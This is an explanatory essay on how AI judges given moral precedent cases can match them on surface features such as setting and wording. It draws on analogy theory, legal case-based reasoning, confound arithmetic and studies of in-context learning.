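# When AI judges follow moral precedents on their surface: topic and wording in place of morally relevant features

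## What is surface matching, and what would a sound use of precedent look like?

Surface matching is an error an AI judge can make when it reasons from precedent cases given to it as guidance. An AI judge is a language model that gives verdicts or scores on cases or on another model's answers, and a precedent case is a described situation with a verdict and sometimes reasons. In surface matching, the judge applies a precedent's verdict to a new case because the two share a topic, setting, vocabulary or type of scenario, even though the new case may lack the facts that decided the precedent. These surface features do not by themselves bear on the verdict, unlike morally relevant features such as consent, intent and harm to others.

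Psychologists and legal theorists developed most of the concepts needed to describe surface matching, and they had human reasoners in mind. These concepts define the error and the standard that makes it an error, but only experiments can show how often AI judges make it.

### Why developers give judges worked cases

Chatbot developers first relied on human judges. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer trains a model to predict text. People then compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one in each pair according to some policy. The developer uses many of these choices to build a reward model, a second AI that scores any answer, and then trains the first model to write answers that score well. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to define "helpful", because annotators can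 recognise a helpful answer without being able to say what makes it helpful.

Human rankings are expensive, though, and no budget covers every situation in which a model might need guidance. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, therefore replaced the annotators with an AI judge. In its method, Constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a written list of principles, and its preferences become the training labels for the reward model. The judge's mistakes carry over into training. If the judge marks down every answer that condones a disclosure in a hospital, the reward model will tend to learn the same pattern, and so will the model that a developer trains against it.

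Written principles leave a lot open to interpretation. In an extreme case, researchers at Anthropic gave a model roughly one instruction, to do what is good for humanity. Caputo reports that it detected harmful content better than a model trained on human feedback. But the researchers acknowledged that the AI has to interpret the phrase for itself, using whatever its training text happened to contain. More specific principles steer a model better, but they still need interpretation, because a rule about how to read a rule also contains general words. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attributed this to the nature of language. He held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a fringe where somebody has to make a fresh choice.

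Developers hope worked cases will fill in the fringe. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure for collecting such cases and began testing it on legal advice. They gathered 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot, many of them from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered questions alongside five types of response, ranging from a content warning to a specific answer with facts, and named the "key dimensions" on which their choice of response depended. In one question, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy. The experts wanted to know more, including whether some users were minors and whether the advertisers collect data too. GPT-4 then wrote versions of the question that varied a single dimension: the advertisers collect no data, collect it for themselves, or share it with the company.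 Under the procedure, members of the public rate how appropriate each type of response is, and the cases with their ratings make up the repository.

A repository of this kind would give a model precedents for questions it has not seen before. Different communities could build their own repositories, and any model could use them because the cases are not trained into a particular model. Caputo hopes that precedents would make judgments more predictable. A judge with only a principle of fairness applies whatever "fair" meant in its training text, whereas a judge with decided cases can look at what people have counted as fair. Cases also suit a divided public, because people who disagree about moral theory often agree on a verdict, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

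These were hopes, since nobody had yet used the repository to train a model when Caputo wrote. The same research group did have a method called Case Law Grounding, which shows precedents to people and models as they decide. The repository's ratings also concern a chatbot's response rather than whether a person acted rightly. Finally, agreement without shared reasons produces verdicts with no explanation, so an AI judge given only the verdicts has to work out the reasons itself.

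### Six disclosures

Suppose a developer gives an AI judge four precedents about people who disclose private information. The verdict is "wrong" for a nurse who gossips about a patient's diagnosis and for a hospital porter who sells a photograph of a patient. It is "acceptable" for an office clerk who passes on a private message that reveals a planned assault and for an accountant who shows an auditor a private memo that proves fraud.

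In one new case, a nurse tells the night doctor about an overdose that the patient wanted to keep hidden. In another, an office worker reads a colleague's messages aloud for fun. The intended verdicts are that the nurse acted acceptably and the office worker acted wrongly.

A judge can get all four precedents right with the rule "hospital wrong, office acceptable". It can also get them right with a rule about purpose, under which people may pass private information to someone who can use it to stop a serious wrong or injury, but may not spread it for amusement or money. The two rules agree on every precedent, so checking the judge against the precedents can't show which one it follows. They disagree on both new cases. A judge with the hospital rule condemns the nurse who may have saved a life and clears the office worker. It gets both cases wrong, while tossing a coin would get one right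 on average. The setting is a confound, a surface feature that goes together with the verdict in the given cases but not in general. There is also a coverage gap, because no precedent represents a justified disclosure in a hospital.

Hospitals do seem to matter morally, because patients have to confide in the people who treat them, so a nurse plausibly owes more secrecy than a clerk does. No word is therefore inherently a surface feature. "Hospital" often indicates a professional duty, and that duty is morally relevant. But a duty of medical confidence hardly forbids a nurse from informing the doctor on duty, and reading out a colleague's messages isn't harmless fun just because no such duty applies. A judge that reasoned from the duty rather than the hospital setting could still reach the right verdict in both cases.

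### Attributes and relations

Psychologists have terms for the difference between the hospital rule and the rule about purpose. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) set out to explain how people understand comparisons such as "an electric battery is like a reservoir". This comparison holds because both things store energy and release it to power something else. Counting shared features does not explain how people understand it. Batteries and reservoirs may both tend to be cylindrical, but nobody would defend the comparison on that ground, or attack it because batteries are small.

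Gentner separates attributes from relations by how many things they describe. An attribute is a predicate with one argument, as in YELLOW(sun), and a relation takes two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation takes other relations as its arguments, as in CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]. Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet, drops the attributes, and tries to carry the relations over. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass, because mass belongs to a connected system with force, distance and motion, and heat does not. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems the systematicity principle.

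In the disclosure cases, being a hospital worker is an attribute of the teller. Two relations are that the teller tells the hearer a secret and that the hearer can stop a harm. A higher-order relation connects them, because telling the hearer the secret enables the hearer to stop the harm. The case of the clerk with the message about the assault and the case of the nurse with the overdose share all these relations but hardly any attributes.

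Gentner sorts comparisons by whether attributes match, relations match, both do or neither does. With morally relevant features in the place of relations, the sorting gives four kinds of pair:

| | Deciding features agree | Deciding features differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Surfaces agree** | Near analogy (Gentner's "literal similarity"): the nurse who gossips and the porter who sells a photograph. Both work in a hospital and expose a patient for no good reason. | Near disanalogy ("mere appearance"): the nurse who gossips and the nurse who reports the overdose. The job and the kind of secret are the same, but only one of them is getting help. |
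| **Surfaces differ** | Far analogy ("analogy"): the clerk who passes on the message and the nurse who reports the overdose. Each breaks a confidence so that someone can prevent serious harm. | Unrelated pair ("anomaly"): the porter who sells a photograph and the accountant who shows the auditor a memo. |

A sound judge applies a precedent's verdict to a new case when the two cases share the morally relevant features that decided the precedent, even if their topic and wording differ. A judge that matches surfaces goes by topic and wording instead. The two judges behave the same way on near analogies, where both the surface and the deciding features match, and on unrelated pairs, where neither does. They can be told apart only on far analogies (different surface, same deciding features) and near disanalogies (similar surface, different deciding features).

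Gentner wrote little about mere appearance, the category that matters most for this fault. She granted that such matches can be appealing and locally useful, but called their explanatory power sharply limited. That usefulness is part of the problem, because a judge can rely on such matches and do well for a long time. Several studies from the 1980s and early 1990s suggested that people, too, tend to recall past cases by shared surface features and often fail to think of an analogous case even when they demonstrably remember it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that other researchers later disputed these claims.

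Gentner's theory applies only partly to moral cases. It describes how people interpret comparisons, and its distinction between attributes and relations does not match the distinction between morally irrelevant and morally relevant features. The two nurses share a relation, since each discloses a secret that the patient would rather keep. Some attributes also matter a great deal morally. For example, the legal experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted asked whether users were minors, which is an attribute of each individual user. Gentner deliberately made her rules independent of content. She considered adding a preference for appropriate abstractions but rejected it, partly because "appropriate" is hard to define and partly because a theory of analogy must also cover the inappropriate analogies people draw. The theory therefore explains how someone can look past the hospital setting, but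 not which of the remaining similarities should decide the case.

### Factors and distinctions

Lawyers compare cases with a verdict at stake, and they have a more direct tool. Researchers in AI and law gave it a formal shape in two early programs, HYPO and CATO. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, restate the definitions in order to test language models on them. A factor is a legally relevant fact that favours one of the two sides. A case is a set of factors together with an outcome, the side that won. Write F₂ for the factors of the precedent, o₂ for the side that won it, and F₁ for the factors of the new case, whose outcome is still open. A factor f is a distinction between the cases if it meets either of these conditions:

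- f is in F₂ but not in F₁, and f favours o₂. The winner of the precedent had a point in its favour that the new case lacks.
- f is in F₁ but not in F₂, and f favours the side opposed to o₂. The new case contains a point for the losing side that the precedent did not.

Many differences between a precedent and a new case are not grounds for departing from the precedent. For example, if the losing side in the precedent had a point in its favour that the new case lacks, the reason for following the precedent is stronger.

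A judge might compare the nurse who reports the overdose with the precedent of the nurse who gossips, in which "wrong" won over "acceptable". Suppose the precedent has three factors, all favouring "wrong": the patient wants secrecy, the nurse speaks for amusement, and the hearers have no part in the patient's care. In the new case, the patient's wish for secrecy still counts against the nurse, but the other two factors are absent. Two new factors favour "acceptable": the disclosure may prevent a death, and it goes only to a doctor who can act on it. The two missing factors and the two new ones make four distinctions between the cases. The hospital is not a factor because it favours neither side, so a judge that compares the cases in this way cannot match them on it.

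The CATO tradition also has a test for whether a distinction is trivial. Each factor supports one or more broader concerns, strongly or weakly. The nurse's amusement, for example, supports the concern that the teller had no good reason to speak. Someone who wants to apply the gossip precedent to a case without amusement can downplay the difference by finding another factor in the new case that supports the same concern. If the porter's case were the new one, the difference would hardly matter, because he sold the photograph for money rather than for amusement, and money is no better a reason.

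The same move fails in the case of the nurse with the overdose. The closest substitute is the nurse's overriding of the patient's wish, which might weakly suggest a lack of good reason. But the chance of saving the patient's life strongly suggests the opposite, and under the definitions a strong opposing factor blocks weak support. Nothing else in the case makes up for the missing factor, so someone arguing against the precedent can emphasise the distinction. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if one can emphasise it but not downplay it. A significant distinction is a good ground for a different outcome.

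The procedure starts from a list of factors, each marked with the side it favours. People prepared these lists by hand for HYPO and CATO, and Zhang and colleagues also give the models a list of factors instead of a story. An AI judge with four anecdotes in its prompt has to extract the factors from the prose. If it extracts only "hospital" from the two nurses' cases and marks it as favouring "wrong", it can apply the definitions correctly, find no distinction between the cases, and condemn the nurse who called the doctor.

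### The principle behind a likeness

Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, similarly considers supplying the principle that connects two cases the crucial and most difficult step in legal analogy. He breaks the process into five steps. First, a source case has characteristics x, y and z. Second, a target case has x, y and q, or x, y, z and q. Third, the law treats the source case in a certain way. Fourth, a principle that the reasoner announces, creates or discovers while thinking about the two cases together explains that treatment. Fifth, because of what the target shares with the source, the principle also covers the target, which should be treated the same way.

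The source case is the clerk with the message about the assault. It has three features: someone discloses private information without permission (x), the disclosure may prevent serious harm (y), and the setting is an office (z). The case of the nurse with the overdose shares x and y, but its setting is a hospital (q). Whether that difference matters depends on why disclosure is acceptable in the source case. If it is acceptable because it can prevent serious harm, only x and y matter. If it is acceptable because nobody can expect privacy in an office, z is essential and the analogy fails. Comparing the two cases is not enough to show which reason is right.

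Harvard's *Legal Reasoning* gives a simpler example. A court has held that a train is inherently dangerous and a wagon is not, and it must now decide about a car. A car is metal like a train, but it has four wheels and is about as long as a wagon. A more useful idea for the judge is that vehicles under less physical control need more careful regulation. Even comparing metal and wheels presupposes some idea of this kind.

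We cannot choose the principle by its fit with the precedents alone, since the hospital rule fits the four disclosures as well as the rule about purpose does. Ronald Dworkin, whose theory of law Caputo sets against Sunstein's, required more than fit. His ideal judge first rejects principles that clash with most of the important precedents, and then rejects any that do not state a principle of justice. From those that remain, the judge picks the one that shows the legal record in its best moral light. "Hospital wrong, office acceptable" would fail the second test, because nobody could offer it to the nurse as a reason. Caputo points out that a model that merely fits its training data applies no such test.

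Sunstein distrusts grand theories and wants principles at a low level of generality. The rule about preventing harm is probably specific enough, because people with quite different moral views could accept it. Twenty years before he listed the five steps, Sunstein (2001) argued in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* that computers could not reason by analogy, because they could not identify the normative principle that links or separates cases. He limited this claim to the technology of the day, which he compared to an advanced legal search service, so it is not evidence about current language models. But an AI judge would still have to identify such a principle to reason by analogy.

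### The circularity objection

If a principle has to settle which likenesses count, precedents seem to be of no use, because a judge that has the principle can decide the new case without them, and one that lacks it cannot tell which of their features to copy. Sunstein raised this objection against himself in an earlier article that Caputo quotes. Since everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, the objection goes, analogy is "dependent on an apparatus that it is unable to produce". Hart had made a similar point with the example of a father who takes off his hat before entering a church to teach his son to do the same. The boy cannot tell from the act alone which of its features to imitate.

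This is a practical problem for case-based alignment. Caputo objects that the repository method can find the important dimensions of likeness only by asking experts, and that nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate from the cases. The experts' dimensions do help. If a question appears twice with only the user's age changed, and the public's ratings change too, that gives a model some evidence that age matters. Caputo would still rather do without the experts, because they narrow the range of meanings to their own. He would have members of the public judge generated cases and explain their judgments, which would provide information that verdicts alone lack. He also wants the relevant kind of likeness to emerge as a model generates varied cases and people deliberate about them. This is less plausible, because unless someone directs the variation, the cases may differ in setting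 and job title as readily as in consent and harm. Caputo himself calls it impracticable to cover nearly all the possible cases.

Sunstein answers the objection by arguing that people start with convictions about particular cases, rather than deducing them from a principle. Low-level principles develop as people try to make those convictions cohere, so nobody needs a complete set of principles at the start. He adds that reasoners who begin from a high-level principle do no better, and cites *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Justice Holmes used analogies there to serve the general public welfare, a principle so broad that he could make it fit the outcome. He never tested it against narrower principles that would have explained the same precedents.

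But the hospital rule coheres perfectly with the four disclosures. Only someone who already feels that the nurse was right to fetch the doctor would find it incoherent. The reply therefore works for a judge with thousands of background convictions but does little for one with only four. In later work, Sunstein conceded that coherence does not fully settle which analogies to draw and that some theory is necessary.

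Casuistry offers a related reply, and Feng and colleagues count it among the ancestors of their method. Between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, theologians and lawyers used the word for attending closely to the circumstances of a case instead of strictly applying a theory. Some writers on medical ethics have since recommended this kind of reasoning from paradigm cases. A casuist can say that the circle is no worse than the one in which people learn any craft. They begin with cases so clear that nobody disputes the verdict or the reason for it, then move outward in small steps, correcting their sense of what matters as they go. Critics have long complained that a clever reasoner can use casuistry to reach any verdict he likes. The complaint also applies to the disclosure cases, because a judge that is free to choose its paradigm can condemn the nurse by citing the gossip case or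 clear her by citing the clerk's.

Moral particularists go further and deny that moral competence consists in principles at all, partly because the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the pleasure that a disclosure gives its hearers may count in its favour when a friend lets slip some happy news, but it makes things worse when an office worker reads out a colleague's messages. If so, no list of factors that each always favour the same side can be correct in general, and the definitions from HYPO and CATO are at best a good approximation within one area. A particularist can grant that the judge must bring something to the precedents and still find them useful, because the judge brings an ability to see how features combine, which doesn't settle any verdict in advance. This ability is much harder to audit than a list of factors.

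Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, defend a similar view of law without the particularist's wider claims. They argue that analogy begins with perceiving a similarity, but that knowledge, experience and training shape what the reasoner perceives. On this view, a lawyer can see two cases as alike without first stating a rule, and what she sees is still not arbitrary. Stevens (University of Lethbridge) thinks that, with amendments, both the rule account and the analogy account of precedent can survive the standard objections. She prefers accounts that include analogy because a judge always keeps some discretion, and working through the analogy shows the judge the strongest case for following the precedent. This makes precedents useful even to a judge that already has its principles.

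All these replies depend on a reader who already has some competence. Lawyers get theirs from training and practice. A language model may have absorbed a good deal from its training text, and Caputo assumes that a judge with precedents still reads them through "an underlying understanding of justice and fairness". If he is right about a given model, four badly chosen disclosures may do no harm, because the model will discount the hospital as a person would. If the model's grasp is weaker, or if examples in the prompt override it, the model will learn the wrong rule from the same four cases. Philosophy cannot determine which of these happens, and the answer may well differ between models.

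## How do small or unrepresentative case sets mislead a judge?

The confound and the coverage gap in the four disclosures have the same cause. Two of the four combinations of setting and purpose have no precedent:

| | Told to stop a serious wrong or injury | Told for amusement or money |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | No precedent | Wrong: the nurse who gossips, the porter who sells a photograph |
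| **Office** | Acceptable: the clerk who passes on the message, the accountant who shows the memo | No precedent |

A rule about setting and purpose must give a verdict for all four combinations of the two, but the precedents settle only two combinations, so four rules fit the precedents. The first is the rule about purpose, and the second is the hospital rule. The third clears a disclosure only if it happens in an office and prevents harm. The fourth condemns a disclosure only if it happens in a hospital and serves amusement or money. The third and fourth rules each get one of the two new cases right, the nurse with the overdose or the office worker who reads messages aloud. A correct precedent for either missing combination would eliminate the hospital rule.

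The faults can also occur separately. Suppose a developer fills all four squares, so that the setting no longer correlates with the verdict. The judge then gets a case in which a clerk shows the message about the planned assault to the intended victim's brother, who owns a gun and has promised revenge. The clerk wants to prevent harm, but telling this hearer may cause it. None of the precedents involves a dangerous hearer, so they give little reason for either verdict, and the judge has to rely on its training, which may well be enough. A confound is worse in one respect, because the precedents then support the wrong rule, and a judge that is good at finding patterns in its examples can do worse than one that finds none.

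*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which this seems to have happened, though with bets rather than moral cases. The experiment came from a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Hindsight Neglect, one of the eleven winning entries, uses a prompt with ten questions about whether somebody was right to take a bet, each with the correct answer. In one, Michael had a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He lost, and the correct answer is that he made the wrong decision. In all ten examples the good bets won and the bad bets lost. Because of this confound, the answers fit two rules: judge a bet by its expected value, meaning its average result over many repetitions, or judge it by how it turned out. The next question separates the two rules. David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing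 $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The bet loses about $47 on average, so he made the wrong decision even though he won.

Small models answered this kind of question more or less at random. Larger models in several series scored below chance, which McKenzie and colleagues think happened because those models had become able to use the misleading pattern. But GPT-4 did well, and Google's PaLM models recovered at their largest size, so the result is weak evidence about the models that developers use as judges in 2026. It does show that a set of examples can mislead a model without containing any mistakes, since human checkers agreed with every label they sampled.

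### How many cases would be enough?

Suppose a developer describes disclosures by six yes-or-no features: whether the setting is a hospital, whether the secret concerns health, whether its subject is a child, whether the subject consented, whether the teller profits, and whether the hearer can prevent harm. These make 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Ten precedents cover at most ten of them, leaving at least 54 without a verdict. A rule can assign either of two verdicts to each of those 54, so at least 2⁵⁴ rules, about 18 quadrillion, agree with all ten precedents.

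Nearly all of these rules are absurd, and a judge with a reasonable grasp of morality would exclude them. If it also knew that only two of the six features mattered, four well-chosen cases would be enough. The count assumes that every combination can occur and that six features describe a case adequately. Neither is quite true, so the count doesn't estimate how often a judge will fail. It does show how much a judge must rely on background knowledge, because ten cases alone determine so little.

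We can also calculate how often confounds arise by accident. Take n precedents with fixed verdicts, and suppose that an independent toss of a fair coin decides whether an irrelevant detail, such as rain outside the window, appears in each case. The detail appears in exactly the "wrong" cases with probability (1/2)ⁿ and in exactly the "acceptable" cases with the same probability. Either pattern would let a judge predict every verdict from the rain alone, so the chance that a given detail is a perfect confound is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 2^(1−n).

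A short story can easily contain forty irrelevant details. Multiplying by forty gives the expected number of confounds, and the same method gives the number of details that fit all the verdicts or all but one:

| Precedents | Chance that one detail fits every verdict | Expected confounds among 40 details | Expected details that fit with at most one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 5 | 25 |
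| 6 | 1/32 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

With four precedents, a developer should expect about five irrelevant details to predict the verdicts perfectly. Ten precedents look much safer, but a judge that tolerates exceptions may still follow an irrelevant detail that fits nine of the ten verdicts, and the developer should expect nearly one such detail on average.

Details often appear together, as a ward, a nurse and a patient do, which makes confounds cluster but doesn't change their expected number. Treating each detail as a fair coin flip tends to overstate that number when the verdicts split evenly, since a detail that appears in one case in ten would fit four evenly split verdicts only about 1.6% of the time. Assuming that details are independent of the verdicts tends to understate it, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

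Random sampling removes confounds faster than it covers the kinds of case a judge will meet. Each extra precedent halves the expected number of perfect confounds, but if a kind of case makes up 5% of what the judge will meet, each extra precedent cuts the chance of missing it by only a twentieth. Twenty random precedents would all miss that kind with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%, and a developer would need 59 to bring the risk below 5%. If the judge's work consisted of twenty equally common kinds of case, twenty random precedents would leave about seven kinds without an example on average. These figures assume that the precedents come from the same stream as the cases the judge will meet.

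### Why real case sets are worse than random ones

Developers take precedents from recorded cases, and people tend to record a case because it was hard, famous or recent. The precedents are therefore rarely a random sample.

The hospital disclosures that get written up as moral cases tend to be the wrongful ones. Nurses tell doctors private things about patients on every shift, and nobody records it, but a nurse who gossips may bring about a complaint, a hearing and a newspaper story. In offices, the disclosures that people remember are often those of whistleblowers. Even a careful developer who collected well-documented cases from both places could easily end up with something like the four precedents. More cases from the same files wouldn't help much, because "hospital" would still go together with "wrong". The reassuring figure for ten precedents assumes that settings and verdicts are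 paired by chance, as if by coin toss, and cases in a complaints file aren't selected that way.

If one person writes all the precedents, that person's habits of wording create confounds too, because a writer will probably describe a disclosure they disapprove of differently from one that seems justified. In the four disclosures, the people who act wrongly "gossip" and "sell", and the people who act acceptably "pass on" and "show", so a judge could get every precedent right from the verbs alone. Some of these verbs carry moral information, since selling a photograph implies a motive. But a judge that relied on them would get the overdose case wrong if someone described the nurse as "gossiping to the night doctor".

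Lawyers have long argued about whether individual cases are a good basis for general rules. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes considered it a merit of the common law that a court decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards. Supporters of this view think a real dispute shows a court how a rule will work in practice. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that the dispute may do more to distort the rule than to improve it. Holmes had granted that great cases and hard cases make bad law, and Schauer suspects that ordinary cases do too.

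He argues that a court announcing a rule has to guess what future cases under it will look like, and tends to treat the case in front of it as typical. He cites three findings from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (availability), so a hurricane last week makes them overestimate the chance of one in the next ten years. They adjust too little from whatever they considered first, even when an experimenter tells them to ignore it (anchoring). The features that stand out in the first case also affect which other considerations they attend to (issue framing). The duty to decide the case makes these errors worse, because a judge who wants justice for the people in the courtroom will look for a rule that delivers it, regardless of how it affects others later.

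One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case in which the US Supreme Court made it very hard for public officials to win libel suits. The plaintiff was a powerful official in Alabama, and the judgment he had won threatened the civil rights movement. Schauer doubts that the justices would have adopted so strict a rule if someone had simply asked them for a rule about public figures, and notes that no other country endorsed it in the next forty years. Another example is *Kumho Tire*, a 1999 case on when courts should admit expert testimony. The expert blamed a manufacturing or design defect for the failure of a tyre that its owners had worn bald and repaired badly several times. The Court made a rule well suited to bogus experts, but it had no serious data on how common such experts were.

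These examples show that distortion can happen, but not how often. Schauer admits this, and adds that he may have been subject to the same bias when he picked them. He also doesn't claim that *Sullivan* was wrong. His argument may not carry over to AI judges, because availability and anchoring are findings about people. Whether a language model overweights the precedents in its prompt in the same way is a separate empirical question.

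Another part of his argument does not depend on psychology. Litigants tend to settle when the outcome is clear, so the disputes that reach an appeal court are disproportionately those that either side could win. A rule may work 99% of the time and still look bad to a court that sees only the other 1%. Mistaken rules also become harder to correct, because once such a rule makes the outcome clear, the losing side has less reason to go to court and give judges a chance to change it.

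A similar selection can affect any set of moral precedents, whether a person or an AI reads it. If a developer gathers the cases that people argue about, the judge sees many borderline cases for each rule and very few clear ones. A nurse who reports an overdose to the doctor on duty is so plainly in the right that nobody would think to include her case. This may be the most likely way for a coverage gap to arise, and it is hard for a developer to avoid because a careful person would consider the missing cases too obvious to write down.

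One response is to decide in advance which kinds of case a set must contain. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for testing models on ad hoc collections that do not cover a plausible range of situations. They instead built a grid of 200 cells by crossing 50 combinations of moral concern, drawn from categories such as care, fairness and loyalty, with four social domains, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short cases, and automatic checks rejected 318. The researchers then selected five per cell, except in four cells, mostly involving sanctity, that had only three or four usable cases.

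The set was built to test whether models notice morally relevant features, so its cases aren't precedents with verdicts. It would need some changes to serve as a model for a precedent set. The grid guarantees that loyalty comes up at work as well as at home, but it doesn't guarantee that disloyalty at work is sometimes acceptable and sometimes wrong, so a set could fill all 200 cells and still contain the hospital confound. A single model also wrote every case, and the selection favoured the clearest examples of each concern, which skews the set in the opposite direction from a court's skew towards hard cases.

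### The defence of deciding case by case

Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) replies to Schauer by comparing courts with legislatures, and first describes more evidence against courts. In one experiment, people set compensation for the family of a pilot who survived a plane crash and then froze to death while walking to safety. They awarded more when he had walked 99 miles than when he had walked one, although the loss was the same. In another, people decided whether somebody was liable for a defamatory post on an internet bulletin board, which partly depended on whether such a board is like a newspaper. Evidence of the defendant's good or bad character changed both their verdict and their view of whether the internet resembles a newspaper. This second result is relevant to precedent because it suggests that people can adjust an analogy to suit the verdict they already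 want, though the experiments tested people rather than AI judges.

But Rachlinski thinks courts have protections that legislatures lack. Many courts consider the same problem in parallel, and others review their decisions from a greater distance. Courts also see a problem from different sides. A legislature that considers banning low introductory rates on credit cards will see consumers asking for protection at the expense of business. A court may see a consumer suing a bank one month and a bank suing a consumer the next, which makes it easier to notice how much depends on who is asking for what. As cases accumulate, judges can also find the categories that matter. American courts have sorted the many ways products injure people into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn.

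Rachlinski argues that legislatures can fit a law too closely to a single story. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Congress responded with a law on abandoned waste sites, CERCLA, which imposed strict liability on the companies involved and required a high standard of cleanup. This suited Love Canal, where many families lived above the waste and the one company that had dumped it was able to pay. At many other sites, some of the companies were insolvent, so the others paid too much, and the cleanup standards were wasteful on undeveloped land. Rachlinski compares this to overfitting in statistics, where an equation matches the quirks of one data set so closely that it predicts new data badly.

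He adds that legislatures have nothing like R-squared, the statistic that measures how well an equation fits its data. This part of the comparison doesn't quite work, because an overfitted equation usually has a high R-squared on the data that produced it. The hospital rule likewise fits its four precedents perfectly, and only cases outside the set would reveal the overfitting.

Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006) offers a defence that applies more directly to judges with precedents. She accepts Schauer's account of the biases and agrees that judges should decide on narrow grounds. But she thinks the habit of looking for analogies in earlier decisions partly corrects these biases, because it forces a judge to think about situations other than the one in court. Courts can also treat a rule as provisional until it has worked in a good number of cases. She says that her points are analytical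 and that she has no data.

This seems right for a judge with a large and varied body of past decisions, but much less so for one with a small, skewed set. A judge who reads ten complaints about hospital staff gets a broader view of complaints but not of hospitals. Most of the protections Rachlinski describes also come from the court system rather than from precedent itself. An AI judge that applies one prompt to thousands of cases is like a single court with no appeals and no rival courts, where nobody argues that the last case was unusual. This makes the developer who wrote the prompt more like Congress after Love Canal than a common-law court. Rachlinski concludes that neither courts nor legislatures make better rules in general, and that the answer depends on the problem. For AI judges, it probably depends on how much of the surrounding court system the developer is willing to build.

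### What happens to the training labels

When a developer uses an AI judge to label training data, a fault in the judge's precedents can affect many labels. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 disclosures, and 15% of them fall in the two empty squares of the table, half in each. Because it follows the hospital rule, it gets all 1,500 of these wrong. If it gets the rest right, it agrees with the correct verdicts 85% of the time.

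A high agreement rate might well satisfy the developer. Kilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general-purpose benchmarks. In the same literature, such judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers like their own. A judge can therefore agree with people most of the time and still make systematic errors. However, these findings come from comparing chatbot answers, not from applying moral precedents.

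The direction of the errors matters because random errors tend to cancel out. A judge that also erred on 15% of items, but at random, would correctly label around 640 of the 750 disclosures that resemble the nurse with the overdose. A reward model that learned the most common label for that kind of case would then learn the right one. The developer could reduce the noise further by collecting several independent labels per item. A majority vote of three would be wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority vote of five less than 3%. The judge with the hospital rule labels all 750 disclosures "wrong". Asking it again produces the same answer, and a larger dataset only reinforces the mistake in the reward model.

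Some simple checks, such as counting verdicts, would miss it. All 1,500 errors follow the hospital rule, but the judge condemns 750 acceptable hospital disclosures and clears 750 wrongful office ones, so the total number of "wrong" verdicts is correct. A milder fault is even harder to see. If the judge erred on only half of the items in the empty squares, overall agreement would rise to 92.5%, while its accuracy in those squares would be 50%, no better than chance. A developer who sorted the errors by setting and purpose would find the problem immediately, but would first have to suspect that these are the features to sort by.

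These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of a reward model. An actual reward model generalises across cases rather than keeping a separate tally for each kind. Its earlier training on ordinary text might reduce the effect of some of the bad labels, but it might equally extend the hospital rule to clinics and pharmacies that never appeared in the data. The arithmetic shows only that more labels from the same judge cannot correct the error.

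The damage would grow if the developer saved the judge's verdicts as new precedents. Schauer warns that following precedent makes early mistakes harder to undo, and Sherwin concedes that strict adherence does this, though a court can overrule itself. In the disclosure example, saving the verdicts would put 750 wrong precedents in each of the two empty squares, so a developer who then checked for coverage gaps would find none.

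## Why do language models pick up topic and wording from examples?

The four disclosures give an AI judge no evidence for choosing between the hospital rule and the rule about purpose. A judge that follows the hospital rule must get that preference from its training or from the way it uses examples. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning. The model adapts to examples in its prompt without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Researchers have studied this mostly with reviews, bets and invented labels, so most of the evidence here comes from related tasks. The one study below that concerns morality asks models for verdicts without giving them precedents.

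### From an example to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head scores the earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A precedent can affect the verdict only through these heads.

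The best-known kind is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as one of a pair. At each token, the first head records the token before it. The induction head then looks for a record that matches the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed last time. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. Olsson and colleagues suspected that large models also use a looser version, which finds earlier text that is similar to the current text but not identical. In small models, they showed that removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

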